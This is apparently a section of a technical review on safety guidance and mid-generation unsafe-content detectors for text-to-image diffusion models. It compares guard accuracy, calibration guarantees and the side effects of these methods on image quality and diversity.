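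*Blink of an eye* (2025) calculates the window for data that form two round Gaussian clusters. The window lies around the time $\ln\lVert\mu\rVert$, where $\lVert\mu\rVert$ measures how far apart the clusters are, and its width does not depend on the number of dimensions. If the signal shrinks as $e^{-T}$ during noising, this is the time $T$ at which the separation has shrunk to about the size of the noise, which corresponds to a signal fraction of $\bar\alpha = 1/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Sampling therefore settles the choice between very different images early and the choice between similar ones late.

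Moreira, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models*, tested when guidance works best. They guided models towards chosen classes only within 100 steps either side of a chosen noise level, on a scale of 1,000 steps. Guidance worked best where noisy images changed from containing almost no recoverable information to containing most of it, around step 400 for CIFAR-10's small photographs and around step 700 for a collection of celebrity portraits. At higher noise the guidance had no stable signal to follow, and at lower noise the image was already settled.

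Jaiswal and Farooque found a similar pattern in the size of the learned correction, which approximates the exact one. For two constraints on CIFAR-10, the average correction peaked near steps 500 and 700. At step 999, the noisiest, it was about a quarter as large. This fits their proof that information about the constraint fades as noise increases.

The strongest recommendation to leave the early steps alone comes from work on image quality. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, found that classifier-free guidance is harmful at high noise levels, helpful in the middle and largely unnecessary at the end. With a large ImageNet model, limiting guidance to 6 of 32 steps improved FID from 1.81 to 1.40. In a one-dimensional example with perfect denoisers, strong early guidance drove samples far outside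 the data distribution, and one of the two correct groups of outputs almost disappeared.

This finding applies only indirectly to safety. Outside the chosen interval, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues set the guidance scale to 1, which removed the exaggeration of the prompt but kept the conditioning. By analogy, an exact safety correction with a weight of 1 may be harmless at high noise even if a correction several times too strong is harmful.

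### Putting the results on one scale

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing step numbers across models. Step 700 of 1,000 corresponds to different amounts of noise in different models because their noise schedules differ. The table converts the results to the signal fraction $\bar\alpha$, then to the time at which Stable Diffusion reaches the same fraction. The papers do not report these conversions, which assume the usual Stable Diffusion schedule, evenly spaced steps, and the original DDPM schedule for CIFAR-10 and the portraits.

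| Finding | Level as reported | $\bar\alpha$ | Time in Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best windows in *Safety-Guided Flow* | 1.0 to 0.8 or 0.6 | 0.005 to 0.04 or 0.16 | 1.0 to 0.8 or 0.6 |
| Peak for nouns in negative prompts | Step 5 of 30 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Largest learned push, red pixels | 500 of 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Largest learned push, brighter top half | 700 of 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
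| Best class guidance, CIFAR-10 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Best guidance, portraits | 700 of 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| Interval for stronger prompt guidance, SDXL | Noise-to-signal ratio 5.42 to 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.07 |

Most of the "middle" results fall in the first 45% of a Stable Diffusion run. Stable Diffusion's schedule starts at a signal fraction of about 0.005, whereas the DDPM schedule starts at about 0.00004, so Stable Diffusion has no steps as noisy as those at which Jaiswal and Farooque measured a weak correction.

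The peak found by Ban and colleagues also lies inside the best window of *Safety-Guided Flow*, 1.0–0.8. That window covers the first six of 30 steps, so the test could not distinguish steps 1 to 3, where reverse activation occurred, from steps 5 and 6. Only the SDXL interval still conflicts, since it starts almost exactly where this window ends. That interval concerns exaggerated guidance towards a prompt.

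Two noisy samples with the same signal fraction can carry different amounts of information, because a larger image has more pixels from which to recognise a shape through the noise, and Stable Diffusion works on compressed latents rather than pixels. Converting to signal fractions removes one source of disagreement but does not identify the best window for a particular kind of content.

### How much early correction a prompt needs

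The two-outcome example also suggests why prompts differ. At $\bar\alpha = 0.01$, which Stable Diffusion reaches at about $t = 0.94$, the exact correction at $x = 0$ is 0.202 times the overall share of unsafe images. It is about 0.02 if 10% of outputs are unsafe and 0.19 if 96.2% are, so the same noisy sample needs a correction almost ten times as large for the more dangerous prompt.

It is also possible to calculate when exact conditioning does most of its work. Conditioning on safety multiplies the probability of a run down to noise level $t$ by $h(x_t,t)/P(\text{safe})$. The change accumulated by that point, measured as a KL divergence, is therefore

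$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{h(x_t,t)}{P(\text{safe})}\;\middle|\;\text{safe}\right].$$

This includes the adjustment of the starting noise and grows to $-\log P(\text{safe})$ by the end of the run. The table shows the share already accumulated at three times on Stable Diffusion's schedule, for outcomes at $\pm1$ and for outcomes ten times as far apart:

| Outcomes | Unsafe share | By $t=0.8$ | By $t=0.6$ | By $t=0.4$ |
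|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm1$ | 10% | 0.8% | 4% | 22% |
| $\pm1$ | 96.2% | 2% | 11% | 36% |
| $\pm10$ | 10% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| $\pm10$ | 96.2% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

Timing depends much more on the distance between safe and unsafe images than on the share of images that are unsafe. A nude figure and a safe alternative with a completely different composition must diverge early in sampling, while images that differ only by a small wound can diverge later.

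The unsafe share mainly affects how much early correction is necessary. For outcomes at $\pm1$, the change accumulated by $t=0.8$ is 0.0008 nats at a 10% unsafe share and 0.071 nats at 96.2%, about 90 times as much. Early intervention therefore suits prompts that are likely to give unsafe images. The same push on a mostly harmless prompt would mainly alter images that would have been safe anyway.

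This partly fits both sets of experiments. The window tests used adversarial prompts, and with SAFREE active, 28% to 60% of the images were still unsafe before the extra push. At $\bar\alpha=0.01$ and $x=0$, those shares imply a correction of 0.06 to 0.12. In the examples of reverse activation, the object did not appear without the negative prompt, so an exact correction would probably have been close to zero. The calculation does not explain why additional late guidance increased nudity, since an exact correction would never increase it.

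A method that adapts its early guidance to the prompt must assess the danger before the image has formed. Yu and Moon argue that safety guidance should be prominent early and limited later, because prompts mainly influence the early steps. But the 10 steps their SP-Guard uses to assess the prompt cover the whole window from 1.0 to 0.8. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns the schedule by training a small network to set the direction and strength of guidance at selected steps, with rewards for intermediate steps as well as the finished image.

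### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test would measure when the outcome is decided. Researchers could pause unguided runs of a stochastic sampler at ten noise levels and, from each pause, finish the run 50 times with fresh noise. The share of unsafe final images estimates $q$ at that point. With 20 runs per prompt, this takes 10,000 images for each prompt. The prompts should have unguided unsafe rates near 10%, 50% and 95%, and the unsafe content should range from whole figures to small details.

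The researchers could then guide the same prompts in windows of width 0.05, keeping the KL divergence from the unguided process equal across windows. Fixing strength times duration, as *Safety-Guided Flow* does, would not keep it equal, because the same push produces a larger divergence when the sampler injects less noise. They should also test longer windows, because the harm from guidance seems to build up over consecutive steps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consistently underestimated this harm when they switched guidance on or off at single steps.

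They would compare the windows by unsafe rate and by distance from safe images obtained by rejection sampling. If the best window shifts with the time at which $q$ separates into high and low values, each kind of content needs its own schedule. If the earliest window works best even for details that form late in sampling, early guidance must help for a reason that the calculation above leaves out.

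## Latent guards: detecting unsafe generations and stopping them

If a model settles much of an image's content early in sampling, a detector may be able to recognise an unsafe image long before it is finished. Such a detector, called a latent guard, reads values the model already computes and either stops the run or lets it continue unchanged. A guard only needs a score that is usually higher for unsafe runs than for safe ones, whereas steering needs the gradient of $\log h$, which can be wrong even when the estimate of $h$ is accurate.

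### What the guards read

Guards that check only the prompt need the least compute. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) compares the prompt's embedding with a list of forbidden concepts before sampling begins. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of prompts such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed", so that it places an unsafe prompt close to the concept it contains and the safe version far away. The guard blocks any prompt that is too close to a listed concept. A provider can edit the list without retraining, and checking 578 concepts takes about a millisecond.

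They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one (0.5 is chance). On their own CoPro prompts, the AUC was 0.985 when the prompt named a listed concept and 0.908 when adversarial text replaced the name. It was only 0.749 on I2P prompts mixed with harmless captions.

A guard that reads only the prompt cannot take the random noise into account, so it has to block every image from a prompt or none. Liu, Zhang and Long (2026), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, generated ten images from each of 7,640 prompts and labelled every image. About 90% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe image, but only 54% of all the images were unsafe, so the prompts that gave unsafe images also gave safe ones about 40% of the time.

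The guard Wukong reads features inside the network at step 10 of 50. It reuses the weights that the image model uses to link words to parts of the picture, and checks for seven kinds of harm. Its training labels describe finished images, so two runs of the same prompt can have different labels. Its AUC was 0.955 on its authors' test set and 0.877 on I2P, compared with 0.693 and 0.616 for Latent Guard. Wukong's AUC already exceeded 0.7 after a single step.

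In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) apply a small classifier to the predicted noise at step 5 of 50. Their method, In-Generation Detection (IGD), had an average accuracy of 92.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of unsafe prompts, IGD also flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in a test with ordinary unsafe prompts and 7% in a test with adversarial ones. In the test with ordinary unsafe prompts, accuracy fell from 91.0% at step 5 to 80.8% at step 15, then rose to 90.3% at step 50.

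These figures may partly reflect writing style. IGD's unsafe training examples came from I2P, a set of prompts people wrote for image generators, and its safe examples were photo captions. Liu, Zhang and Long classified only 32% of the images from I2P prompts as unsafe. A classifier could therefore separate the two collections fairly well by distinguishing generator prompts from captions.

Wukong and IGD need a new classifier for each image model, because models encode their latents differently. *FlowGuard* avoids this by converting the latents of nine models into small, rough pictures that a single classifier can process. Each model's decoder is a linear map that can be fitted to as few as 100 examples. A filter then removes fine detail, which at this stage is mostly noise. At step 20 of 50, the classifier caught 88% to 94% of unsafe images from the five models used in training and 65% to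 87% from the four others. An ordinary image classifier flagged all the rough pictures as unsafe, including those of safe images.

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks the prompt embedding first and the predicted clean latent later. The predicted clean latent already has most of the noise removed, unlike the noisy latent that FlowGuard decodes. After 44% to 50% of the steps, InGuard's latent detector had an F1 score only 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of a classifier applied to finished images. F1 combines the share of unsafe images caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

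### Reading the effect of the prompt

Yu and Moon's SP-Guard estimates how dangerous a prompt is from the difference between the network's prompted and unprompted outputs, which classifier-free guidance already computes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, take the same difference inside the network. Their method, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), works as follows:

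1. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, take the activations of one intermediate layer and subtract the unprompted values $H_t^{\varnothing}$ from the prompted values $H_t^{c}$.
2. For each channel of the difference $D_t = H_t^{c} - H_t^{\varnothing}$, compute the mean and the root mean square over all positions in the image.
3. Combine the numbers from the three steps, compress them to 128 components and apply a linear classifier.
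4. After step 15, stop the run if the score exceeds a threshold set on safe examples.

The mean preserves the sign of the prompt's effect on a channel, while the root mean square preserves its size even where positive and negative values cancel out. At a 5% false alarm rate, CSTI caught 85.9% of unsafe inputs using means alone, 82.6% using root mean squares alone and 94.5% using both.

Li, Wu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each image model and type of harm, using 144 examples of that harm and 256 harmless examples, with no adversarial prompts. The table shows the share of unsafe inputs each guard caught at a 5% false alarm rate. These shares are averages over six sets of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts, weighting nudity and violence equally. The last column shows how much time CSTI saves when it stops a run.

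| Image model | Latent Guard | IGD | Wukong | CSTI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.3% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 94.9% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40.3% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 94.8% | 70% |
| SDXL | 42.0% | 83.8% | 80.0% | 94.8% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 42.8% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 92.4% | 61% |
| Z-Image | 41.2% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 95.8% | 62% |

CSTI's lowest rate on any set was 78.4%, for MMA-Diffusion prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Most of the signal is present very early. Using step 5 alone, CSTI caught 88.4% of the nudity inputs and 85.2% of the violence inputs.

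In a harder test for false alarms, Li, Wu and colleagues used 1,600 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, taken from the OVERT benchmark. They had first adapted the trainable guards with 200 other OVERT prompts. CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3% of the test prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Latent Guard wrongly flagged 16.4% and 14.2%, and Wukong 20.4% and 18.2%. They do not report how many unsafe inputs the adapted guards still caught, which matters because a guard that never flagged anything would score 0% on this test.

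### What the calibration guarantees

CSTI's threshold comes from the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of $n$ safe examples that the classifier did not see in training. For a new input with score $s$, the guard computes

$$p_{\text{safe}}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and stops the run if this value is at most $\alpha$. Despite its name, $p_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is a rank, not the probability that the input is safe. With $n = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.075$, the guard stops a run when at most 14 of the 200 safe examples score as high.

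Suppose a new safe input is exchangeable with the 200 calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the 201 inputs is equally likely. This holds when all of them are drawn at random from the same source. Apart from ties, the new input's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 201, so the chance that it ranks in the top 15 is at most 15/201, or about 7.5%, however good the classifier is.

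This bound holds on average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 200, the true false-alarm rate typically differs from 7.5% by about two percentage points. The bound also fails if real requests differ from the calibration examples, for instance if users ask for more swimwear or medical pictures.

The measured false-alarm rates suggest that such a difference existed even in the experiments. The full method averaged 4.2%. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained and calibrated versions that read a single step, the rates were 15.9% for step 5, 13.5% for step 10 and 10.4% for step 15. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 15.9% and 7.5%, so the calibration and test prompts were probably not exchangeable.

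The detection rates in the table use a different threshold, chosen so that at most 15 of the 300 harmless test prompts caused a false alarm. This makes the comparison between guards fair, but a provider has to set the threshold before seeing the requests it will apply to.

The calibration does not bound how many unsafe images get through. A guard that scored runs at random would satisfy the same 7.5% bound while missing more than 90% of unsafe runs. Bounding misses would require a representative sample of unsafe inputs, but attackers can change their prompts after the provider collects it.

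### How a guard conditions the output

A guard does not alter the runs it accepts. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that it accepts a run that would end in the image $x$. The accepted images then follow

$$p_{\text{acc}}(x) = \frac{a(x)\,p(x)}{\int a(x')\,p(x')\,dx'} .$$

This is the model's distribution conditioned on acceptance. It equals $p_{\text{safe}}$ if the detector is perfect, in which case the guard performs rejection sampling but stops unsafe generations early. False alarms do not distort the distribution if they are equally likely for all safe images. In practice, safe images that resemble unsafe ones are more likely to cause a false alarm, so they become rarer among the accepted images. If a guard accepts 95% of landscapes and 80% of beach photographs, the ratio of beach photographs to landscapes falls by 16%.

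Missed detections matter much more when a prompt usually gives unsafe images. The following table assumes that a guard catches 95% of unsafe runs and stops 5% of safe ones:

| Unsafe share before the guard | Runs accepted | Unsafe share of accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 96.2% | 8% | 57% |

The last row uses the unguided rate for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the MMA-Diffusion prompts. At that rate, the guard would have to catch 99.96% of unsafe runs to bring the unsafe share of accepted images down to 1%. These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not a prediction for CSTI, because Li, Wu and colleagues label inputs rather than outputs, so stopping an attack prompt counts as a correct detection even if the image would have been safe.

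With a stochastic sampler, even a guard that computed the exact probability of an unsafe output would make mistakes, because the remaining noise can still change the output. In the two-outcome example, suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe. At the noise level that Stable Diffusion reaches after 15 of 50 steps, the best possible guard with a 5% false-alarm rate detects only 15% of unsafe runs if the outcomes are $\pm1$, but practically all of them if the outcomes are $\pm10$. With a deterministic sampler, the current sample already determines the output, so a perfect early guard is possible in principle.

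### What the user gets

When Wukong or FlowGuard stops a run, the user gets no image. Liu, Zhang and Long suggest that a service could show a warning. If a service gets few unsafe requests, most of the runs it stops would be safe. For example, if 1% of runs are unsafe, a guard that catches 95% of unsafe runs and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones will stop about 6% of all runs, and 84% of those will be safe.

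The service could instead start again with new noise, since many prompts give both safe and unsafe images. But each new attempt gives the guard another chance to miss an unsafe image. For a prompt with 96.2% unsafe output, the guard in the table releases an unsafe image in 4.8% of single attempts. If the service retries until the guard accepts an image, 57% of requests end with an unsafe one. Users who resubmit a prompt after each refusal have the same advantage. (This assumes that the guard's mistakes are independent between attempts. A guard that mainly responds to the prompt would tend to make the same decision every time.)

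Retrying is much safer if a second detector checks the finished image, and the early guard then saves time. Li, Wu and colleagues measured 2.7 seconds for a full run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.8 seconds for a stopped one. At the rates above, and with a perfect final check, finding a safe image would take about 26 seconds on average with the early guard and 70 seconds without it. The accepted images would follow $p_{\text{safe}}$ if the early guard were equally likely to reject any safe image by mistake.

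*InGuard* adds a third option, editing the prompt. Its first classifier blocks the most dangerous prompts, lets harmless ones pass and sends the rest to an editing step similar to SAFREE. Unlike SAFREE, this step projects a token onto the space of the prompt before removing the token's unsafe component, so the projection cannot restore that component. It then blends the result with the original token. On the prompts sent for editing, this step made 30% to 68% of the originally unsafe images safe, depending on the image model, compared with 21% to 58% for SAFREE. The latent detector then stops runs that still look unsafe.

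Wang and colleagues report that 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended safely across five recent image models, compared with 44% to 57% without protection, counting stopped requests as safe. When both the prompt and the original image were harmless, the system stopped the run or noticeably changed the image in 2.6% to 4.5% of cases, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for an ordinary combination of a text filter and an image filter. This measure leaves out risky prompts that would have produced safe images, even though exact conditioning would still allow those images.

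### Combining guards with steering

A guard's output can also control how strongly a method steers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detect-and-Guide*, start with the words "nude person" and adjust their embedding on eight labelled images until the network's attention maps mark exposed skin and little else. During sampling, their method, DAG, computes this map at each step and applies a text-based safety push only where the map exceeds 0.01. The strength of the push is

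$$5 \times (\text{share of the image where the map is at least } 0.5) \times (\text{a factor from 1 to 5 that rises with the local map value}).$$

Like the exact correction, this push vanishes when there is no sign of danger and grows as the signs become stronger. But it depends on both the size of the unsafe region and the detector's certainty, whereas the exact weight depends only on the probability that the final image will be unsafe. A small nude figure in the background therefore gets a weak push even if the detector is sure about it.

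DAG reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images from sexual I2P prompts from 1,070 to 86, compared with 207 for the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. Against adversarial prompts, DAG reduced the count by 88% on Ring-A-Bell and 78% on MMA-Diffusion. DAG's detector is much weaker than CSTI when used only to stop unsafe runs. In tests by Li, Wu and colleagues, DAG's detector caught 43% to 60% of unsafe inputs at a 5% false alarm rate, and on most models it did far worse on violence than on nudity.

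A system can also steer first and then apply a guard. With *Decoupled Safety Control* and SAFREE, 16.7% of the images from the MMA-Diffusion prompts were still unsafe. If a guard then caught 95% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones, about 1% of the accepted images would be unsafe, compared with 57% for the guard alone. The real figure could be higher, because the unsafe images that remain after steering may also be the hardest to detect.

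Stopping a generation is most useful when steering it fails. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that some prompts trigger unsafe images the model has memorised, and that these images take shape within the first five steps. Steering after that has little effect because the sample is already far from any safe alternative, but a guard can still discard the run.

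## Side effects on image quality and diversity

Exact conditioning removes the unsafe images and preserves the relative probabilities of the rest. The total variation distance between a model's ordinary output and $p_{\text{safe}}$ is therefore the unsafe share, $1-P(\text{safe})$. If 0.1% of the images for ordinary captions are unsafe, an exact method replaces about 10 images in 10,000. For a prompt with 96.2% unsafe output, nearly every image has to change, and the new ones may look worse if the model's rare safe images are poor. Lower quality on such a prompt may not be caused by the safety method, but harmless prompts should lose almost no quality or diversity.

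Practical methods change harmless images much more than exact conditioning does. A constant guidance weight pushes samples that are already safe, and developers often raise the weight to compensate for a poor estimate of $h$, the probability of a safe image. A weight above 1 distorts the output even when the estimate is perfect.

### What excessive weights do to safe images

The guided densities for a weight above 1 do not come from noising any single distribution, so the sampler does not follow them. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) worked out where the samples end up for a deterministic sampler with exact scores and two equally common classes. One class is spread over the interval from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_2$, and the other over its mirror image below zero. As the weight on the upper class grows, the samples pile up near $\alpha_2$, the end farthest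 from the other class.

A safety guidance weight that is too large favours the safe images that least resemble unsafe ones, although all safe images should keep their relative probabilities. The results of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) fit this pattern, since its stronger settings covered nude figures with progressively more cloth.

Errors in the score make the problem worse. In the same example, strongly guided samples overshoot the interval and then return. Few training examples lie in the region they pass through, so the network's score there may be wrong. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any nonzero average error, there are cases in which a large enough guidance weight leaves almost all samples outside the region the data occupy. They suggest using the largest weight at which samples do not overshoot and return.

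The distortion can take other forms when there are more than two classes. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) found that in mixtures of three Gaussian clusters, extremely strong guidance towards the middle cluster splits it into two.

Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that such distortions largely disappear in high dimensions. They simulated two Gaussian clusters centred at $m$ and $-m$. In 2 dimensions, guidance moved the samples too far out and reduced their variance, but in 200 dimensions these effects were practically absent. In high dimensions, each sample's cluster is determined early, and guidance makes this happen sooner. From then on, the model's ordinary score equals the score for that cluster, so the difference that guidance multiplies is zero and guidance has no further effect.

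This argument does not help constant-weight negative prompting. Suppose $m$ is the safe cluster and $-m$ the unsafe one. Once a sample has committed to the safe cluster, the ordinary score equals the safe score, but negative prompting multiplies the difference between the unsafe score and the ordinary one, which is still large. If the noised clusters have variance $\Gamma_t$, the guided score becomes

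$$\frac{\alpha_t m - x}{\Gamma_t} + w\,\frac{2\alpha_t m}{\Gamma_t} = \frac{\alpha_t(1+2w)\,m - x}{\Gamma_t}.$$

This is the score of a cluster centred at $(1+2w)\,m$, so with $w=1$ the samples end up around $3m$ in any number of dimensions. A trained image model will not follow this formula exactly, but high dimension alone does not prevent guidance from shifting its safe images.

Even for ordinary guidance, the result depends on the number of classes. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe work from 2026 showing that the distortions persist when the number of classes grows exponentially with the dimension, or when the classes form a continuum. In that work, the usual schedules with positive guidance could not prevent the variance from shrinking. Adding a period of negative guidance, which temporarily pushes samples away from the requested class, improved both diversity and class separation in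 latent diffusion models. Text prompts can vary almost continuously, so they may be closer to these cases than to a mixture of two clusters.

Experiments on image models also find distortions. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models trained on ImageNet. Higher guidance scales shifted samples along an axis that the paper's theory had predicted, with no net effect along random axes. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 and found lower diversity, as measured by both recall and the Vendi score. (Recall is the share of real images that have a similar generated image.)

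### Quality on ordinary captions

Most papers measure side effects on COCO captions. The following results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with FID and CLIP score computed on 10,000 captions and one image per caption. ESD and RECE retrain the model, and the other methods act during sampling.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 25.04 | 31.38 |
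| ESD | 27.38 | 30.59 |
| RECE | 33.94 | 30.29 |
| SLD | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 36.59 | 29.10 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 22.55 | 30.66 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 23.73 | 30.36 |
| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 20.95 | 30.36 |

SLD degrades images more than any other method used alone, probably because its safety guidance stays active in many parts of the image even when the prompt is harmless. SAFREE changes FID by only 0.25, probably because it edits only the words it flags as unsafe, and most COCO captions contain none.

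Every safety method lowers the CLIP score, so the images match harmless captions slightly less well. It is useful to compare this loss with the loss on the CoPro prompts, which ask for harmful content. An exact method would lose almost nothing on COCO but could lose several points on CoPro, where a safe image often has to depart from the prompt. The table gives the drop in CLIP score relative to the unprotected model, calculated from figures in Kim and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control*:

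| Method | Drop on COCO | Drop on CoPro |
|---|---|---|
| SLD | 2.10 | 0.16 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 2.28 | 0.86 |
| SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | 2.73 | 0.79 |
| SAFREE | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 1.02 | 1.43 |

SLD and its extensions lose more CLIP score on harmless captions than on harmful prompts. Exact conditioning would lose more on harmful prompts, as SAFREE and its extensions do. The comparison is approximate, because CLIP scores may not have the same scale on both sets and the methods may have used different settings.

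### Why a better FID does not mean unchanged images

The three extensions of SAFREE have a lower FID than the model without any safety method. A method that left harmless images unchanged would score about 25.04, the same as the unprotected model. *Decoupled Safety Control* interprets its score of 20.95 as evidence that it preserves quality on harmless prompts, but a difference of four points in either direction suggests that the method changed the images.

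FID also gives very little information about the size of the change. Its square root is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians fitted to the image features, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Let $F$ be the FID between the images made with and without the safety method. Then

$$\left(\sqrt{25.04}-\sqrt{20.95}\right)^2 \le F \le \left(\sqrt{25.04}+\sqrt{20.95}\right)^2,$$

which puts $F$ anywhere between 0.18 and 92. The two sets could be nearly identical or very different. Computing $F$ directly would be easy, since researchers already have both sets of images.

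Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for Safe Denoiser's lower FID. The first is that classifier-free guidance reduces diversity, and their method may restore some of it because it relies less on the text. They report seeing more variety among images generated from the same prompt. The second is that FID treats the image features as Gaussian, so a small improvement may not be visible. If the first explanation is correct, Safe Denoiser partly undoes a distortion in the original sampler. Users may like the result, but it differs from $p_{\text{safe}}$, which keeps the sampler's usual distribution over safe images.

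The CLIP scores fit this explanation, because weaker guidance towards the prompt would also make images match their captions less closely. Running the unprotected model at a lower guidance scale would test this. If its FID fell to about 22 and its CLIP score to about 30.7, the apparent gain in quality would be explained by weaker guidance rather than by safety.

Sample size also affects FID. When *Decoupled Safety Control* computed FID on all 30,000 captions, the score for its SAFREE version fell from 20.95 to 17.14 and the score for its SLD version from 32.68 to 26.54. These changes are as large as many of the differences between methods. On Stable Diffusion 3, the paper reports an FID of 17.54, compared with 22.99 for SAFREE. The SAFREE figure matches one that Kim and colleagues computed on 10,000 images. The paper specifies 10,000 images for its main table but not for the Stable Diffusion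 3 results, so part of the improvement may come from a larger sample. It gives confidence intervals for attack success rates but not for FID.

FID and precision, the share of generated images that have a similar real image, can also miss damage to individual prompts because they are computed over whole collections of images. When Kim and colleagues steered an ImageNet model away from Chihuahuas, precision fell moderately, from 0.72 to 0.62, and recall from 0.63 to 0.58. But when the model was asked for other classes, a classifier no longer recognised the requested class in most of the images. Precision can miss this because a realistic picture of the wrong object can still count as similar to a real image.

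### Unrelated negative prompts

A more direct test is to generate two images from the same noise, one with the safety method and one without, and compare them. The breakfast test in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, described earlier, does this with related and unrelated negative prompts. It uses the CLIP similarity between the guided and unguided images to measure how much the image changed.

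Exact conditioning should change an image of a breakfast if the negative prompt is an egg and the image would otherwise contain one, but not if the negative prompt is a skyline. Dynamic negative guidance came close to this. It changed images about as much as ordinary negative prompting did when the negative prompt was related to the image, but very little when it was unrelated. Ordinary negative prompting altered a teacup on the breakfast table even when the negative prompt was "the view of a skyline".

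The altered images still matched the user's prompt, so a CLIP score computed against the prompt might not reveal any side effect. The paper suggests that such unnecessary changes could reduce diversity but does not measure this. It also acknowledges that the test needs more prompts and FID measurements.

### Full and early-stopped guidance

Stopping guidance early can preserve image quality. Kim, Kim and Park tested this for *Safety-Guided Flow* and Shielded Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 3, with prompts of the form "a photo of" followed by one of 500 ImageNet classes. The references were ordinary ImageNet photographs, so this tested diversity, not safety. To stop early, they applied guidance only from $t=1.0$ to $t=0.78$. The strength was 1.0 throughout.

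| Guidance | FID | Vendi score | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.77 | 2.88 | 0.139 | 0.883 |
| Safety-Guided Flow, all steps | 36.81 | 3.13 | 0.119 | 0.811 |
| Safety-Guided Flow, early | 31.81 | 3.08 | 0.135 | 0.836 |
| Shielded Diffusion, all steps | 51.76 | 5.56 | 0.300 | 0.530 |
| Shielded Diffusion, early | 48.50 | 5.87 | 0.353 | 0.521 |

In *Safety-Guided Flow*, stopping guidance early avoided 71% of the increase in FID, but FID, precision and recall were still slightly worse than with no guidance. The test itself may have caused some of the increase in FID, because it pushes samples away from real photographs similar to those that FID presumably compares them with.

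Reducing the guidance strength from 1.0 to 0.03 also barely changed the FID for *Safety-Guided Flow*. At 0.03, it was 37.26 with guidance at all steps and 31.95 with early guidance, close to the values in the table. Guidance 33 times weaker should degrade the images less, so something other than the stated strength, perhaps a rescaling step in the software, may control the effect.

Stopping early had a clearer benefit in the memorisation test, where the references were training images that the model had learned to copy.

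| Guidance | Similarity to training images (95th percentile) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 41.19 | 31.78 |
| All steps | 0.317 | 43.07 | 31.35 |
| Early | 0.328 | 32.44 | 30.93 |

Early guidance achieved 91% of the reduction in similarity and had a much lower FID, but it also had the lowest CLIP score.

### Diversity can be too high as well as too low

In the ImageNet test, *Safety-Guided Flow* with early stopping raised the Vendi score by 7%, which Kim, Kim and Park describe as an improvement in diversity, but recall fell slightly. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the Vendi score compares generated images only with each other, so strange or distorted images can raise it. Recall rises only if the added variety resembles real images. Shielded Diffusion raised both measures, but just over half of its images were close to real ones, compared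 with 88% without guidance.

A safety method should preserve the variety of the model's safe images, even though more variety is useful when someone wants several different pictures for one prompt. If a model generates nine golden retrievers for every black retriever, a safety method that makes the numbers equal has changed the distribution, even though the Vendi score may be higher.

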